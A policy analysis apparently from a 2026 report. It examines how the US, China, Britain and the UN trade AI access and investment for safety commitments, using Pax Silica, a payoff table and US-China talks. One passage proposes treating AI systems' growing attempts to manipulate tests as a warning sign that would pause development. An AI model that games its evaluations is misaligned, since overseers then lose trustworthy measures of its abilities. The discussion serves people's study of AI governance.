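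The San Francisco signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology includes software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and digital platforms. The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of national rules that protect both, and proposes five working groups. In return, the signatories can expect protection for private investment and what the declaration describes as mutually beneficial access to new technologies.

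The commitments are political. The declaration has no common list of controlled technologies and no legally binding system of joint export restrictions on China, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 观察者网. Tao (2026) reports in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* that the European Commission has confirmed the original declaration is not legally binding. A government that breaks its commitments risks its standing in Washington but faces no agreed penalty.

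Signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement commit to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A signatory could still test the few most dangerous models and regulate everything else lightly, but if it later wanted broad controls on training, it would have to explain how they fitted its earlier promise. The United States is building goodwill with the countries it would need for a safety coalition while asking them for nearly the opposite of what that coalition would require.

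Governments have offered modest sums so far. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Divided equally among 25 signatories, the full $250 million would come to $10 million each. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund has nearly four times that $250 million to spend.

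A related project might be more useful to a safety agreement than the fund. The State Department has proposed spending up to $50 million on a system that would verify cargo cryptographically, use AI to find suspicious shipments and speed up approved ones, starting in Panama. A similar system could help inspectors track AI chips. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the contract.

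Countries seem to join Pax Silica more for business and diplomatic reasons than for direct aid. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported that officials from at least two dozen countries sought partnerships and investment at the June 2026 summit in Washington. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions new opportunities for European companies. India joined in February as it and the United States repaired relations after a difficult year, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026).

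Even these light commitments have met resistance. *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (Euronews, 2026) reports that before the San Francisco meeting, European Union countries objected to vague definitions, the American use of the word "superintelligence" and possible limits on their freedom to regulate. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. People who have to live beside a project may see it as a burden even when their government welcomes it as a benefit. An agreement that also restricted the country's own AI work would be even harder to defend at home.

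### Who gets the restricted models

The models that developers don't release to the general public could be the most valuable to share, but access to them has come mainly through the developers' own programmes. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. The company widened access again after the American order of June and the later exemption for "trusted partners". Since November, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research have been able to apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

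Britain's AI Security Institute is the clearest example of a foreign government body with special access. It tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, and in December it published results from testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off. The developers learn what skilled testers can get their models to do, and Britain learns what attackers may soon be able to do. In return, Britain contributes expertise but accepts no limit on its own AI development.

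No government is known to have accepted such a limit in return for access to a restricted model. A government that did would need a promise from the US government as well as from the developer, because the US government can order an end to foreign access.

### Offers through the United Nations and the G20

The United Nations offers governments participation without asking for restraint in return. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which all member states can join, and scheduled meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. It also created a scientific panel of 40 experts. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can bind a government.

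Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for a voluntary fund of up to $3 billion to help developing countries obtain computing power, data and skills. Shared equally among 100 countries, $3 billion would give each $30 million. If an advanced chip and its share of a server cost $50,000, a country that spent everything on hardware could buy 600 chips, compared with the 35,000 that the United States authorised for a single company in the Gulf. The fund could still help a country with almost no computing power a lot. But it would distribute money by need, so it would give a country with an advanced programme no reason to slow down.

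Britain's plan is closer to a safety agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes both leaders in AI, the United States and China, and several of the countries they are courting, such as India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

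Burnham has not said what a country would gain by signing or lose by staying out. Britain could start with something easy to offer, such as sharing members' reports of AI incidents only with governments that file their own. This would reward disclosure but probably not persuade anyone to stop a training run. The G20 also works by consensus, and Trump rejected global regulation of AI at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders 11 days before Burnham's announcement, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A compact that the United States would sign may have to consist of national measures that each government chooses for itself.

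### What happens when recipients can choose

Many countries do not have to pick a side. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an article in Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper run from Beijing, reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found in September that many middle powers were joining everything. The article uses this finding to argue against exclusive blocs. The finding also matters for anyone who hopes to get a safety commitment in return for AI.

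Suppose that American models are worth 4 to a country but come with a limit on its AI work that loses it 2.5, while Chinese models are worth 3 and come with no limit. If the country can use only one supplier, it chooses China, because the American offer is worth only 1.5 overall. If it can use both, its choice depends on how much the models overlap. If they do the same jobs, adding the American models gains the country only 1, which is less than the 2.5 it would lose, so it refuses the limit. If they do entirely different jobs, the American models add the full 4, and it accepts.

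Rival offers therefore do the most damage where one supplier's product can replace the other's. This is probably true of translation and office work, which open Chinese models already do well. Advanced chips are harder to replace, and a promise of American military protection is harder still. The American advantage in chips may not last, though. Science and Technology Daily cites a June Associated Press report that US export controls had helped China's chipmakers grow faster.

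Competition also affects what the leaders ask for. Suppose ten countries are choosing between an American and a Chinese offer with equal benefits. Each leader gains 3 from every country that accepts its offer, through sales and diplomatic support. Both leaders gain 1 from every country that restrains its AI development, whichever offer it took. All ten countries take the less demanding offer, or split evenly if the terms are the same. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

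| | China requires restraint | China requires nothing |
|---|---|---|
| United States requires restraint | 25, 25 | 0, 30 |
| United States requires nothing | 30, 0 | 15, 15 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each leader does better by dropping the safety condition whatever the other does, so both end up with 15 instead of the 25 they would get if both kept it. If each country's restraint were worth 2 to the leaders instead of 1, both would get 35 by requiring it, and neither would gain by undercutting the other. The leaders need an enforceable agreement on minimum terms if the value is below 1.5, but above that each only needs confidence that the other will insist on the same terms, much as nuclear exporters did when they adopted a common rule on inspections.

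There is some evidence of this pressure. Critics of the 2025 chip rule, including Microsoft, warned that countries with quotas would turn to Chinese suppliers. But competition does not explain everything, because neither the United States nor China had been asking most recipients for restraint. Competition also benefits recipients, who can get better terms and are less exposed if one supplier cuts them off. A common minimum on safety would preserve much of this benefit, since the two countries could still compete on price, quality and generosity.

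### Safety terms without trust

The two governments have reached some limited agreements. They held official talks on AI in May 2024, and later that year agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI risks then stopped for two years. When Trump visited China in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to resume them. According to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors.

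In September, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. On 19 November in Shenzhen, at their third summit of the year, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, BigGo Finance reported. Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

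These steps required little trust because neither government gave up much. A government has its own reasons to keep humans in charge of its weapons, and a hotline is useful even if the other side is dishonest about most things. Nobody has described how either state would check that humans were making the other's military decisions. The agreements are good evidence that rivals can cooperate where their interests already match, but much weaker evidence that either would make a significant sacrifice by limiting its most advanced models.

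Chinese specialists mostly favour starting small. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggests technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept being absorbed into a risk-assessment system that the United States alone had defined. Cai also warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models. This objection could seriously hinder any joint plan to reserve model access for states that sign an agreement.

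Some American analysts would keep benefits out of US-China talks altogether. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices on problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the talks. This would protect the talks from trade disputes, but it would also remove most of what either side could offer in return for a more demanding commitment. The approach therefore suits a first stage better than a final agreement.

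Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a more ambitious agreement in which the two governments decide in advance on warning signs and on which development steps to slow or pause if they appear. The signs might include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or unusual jumps in computing power. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that both sides prefer to comply.

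If a state caught violating an agreement also lost its shared benefits, less thorough inspections could be enough to deter violations. The inspectors would still need someone to report to, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government yet has an institution that can test models and also has authority over national security and diplomacy.

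Governments can also offer each other benefits other than AI. At Shenzhen the leaders also discussed about $60 billion in tariff reductions and agreed to maintain a trade truce that was due to expire in January. They had already extended the truce by two months in September. The United States and China have kept exchanging economic benefits despite distrusting each other, partly because each can retaliate quickly, the United States with tariffs and China with its control over rare earths. A safety agreement could use the same short cycle, with each renewal of the tariff cuts depending on inspections for the agreed warning signs. Each side would then risk only a few months of benefits, unless AI advanced so far in those months that retaliation no longer mattered.
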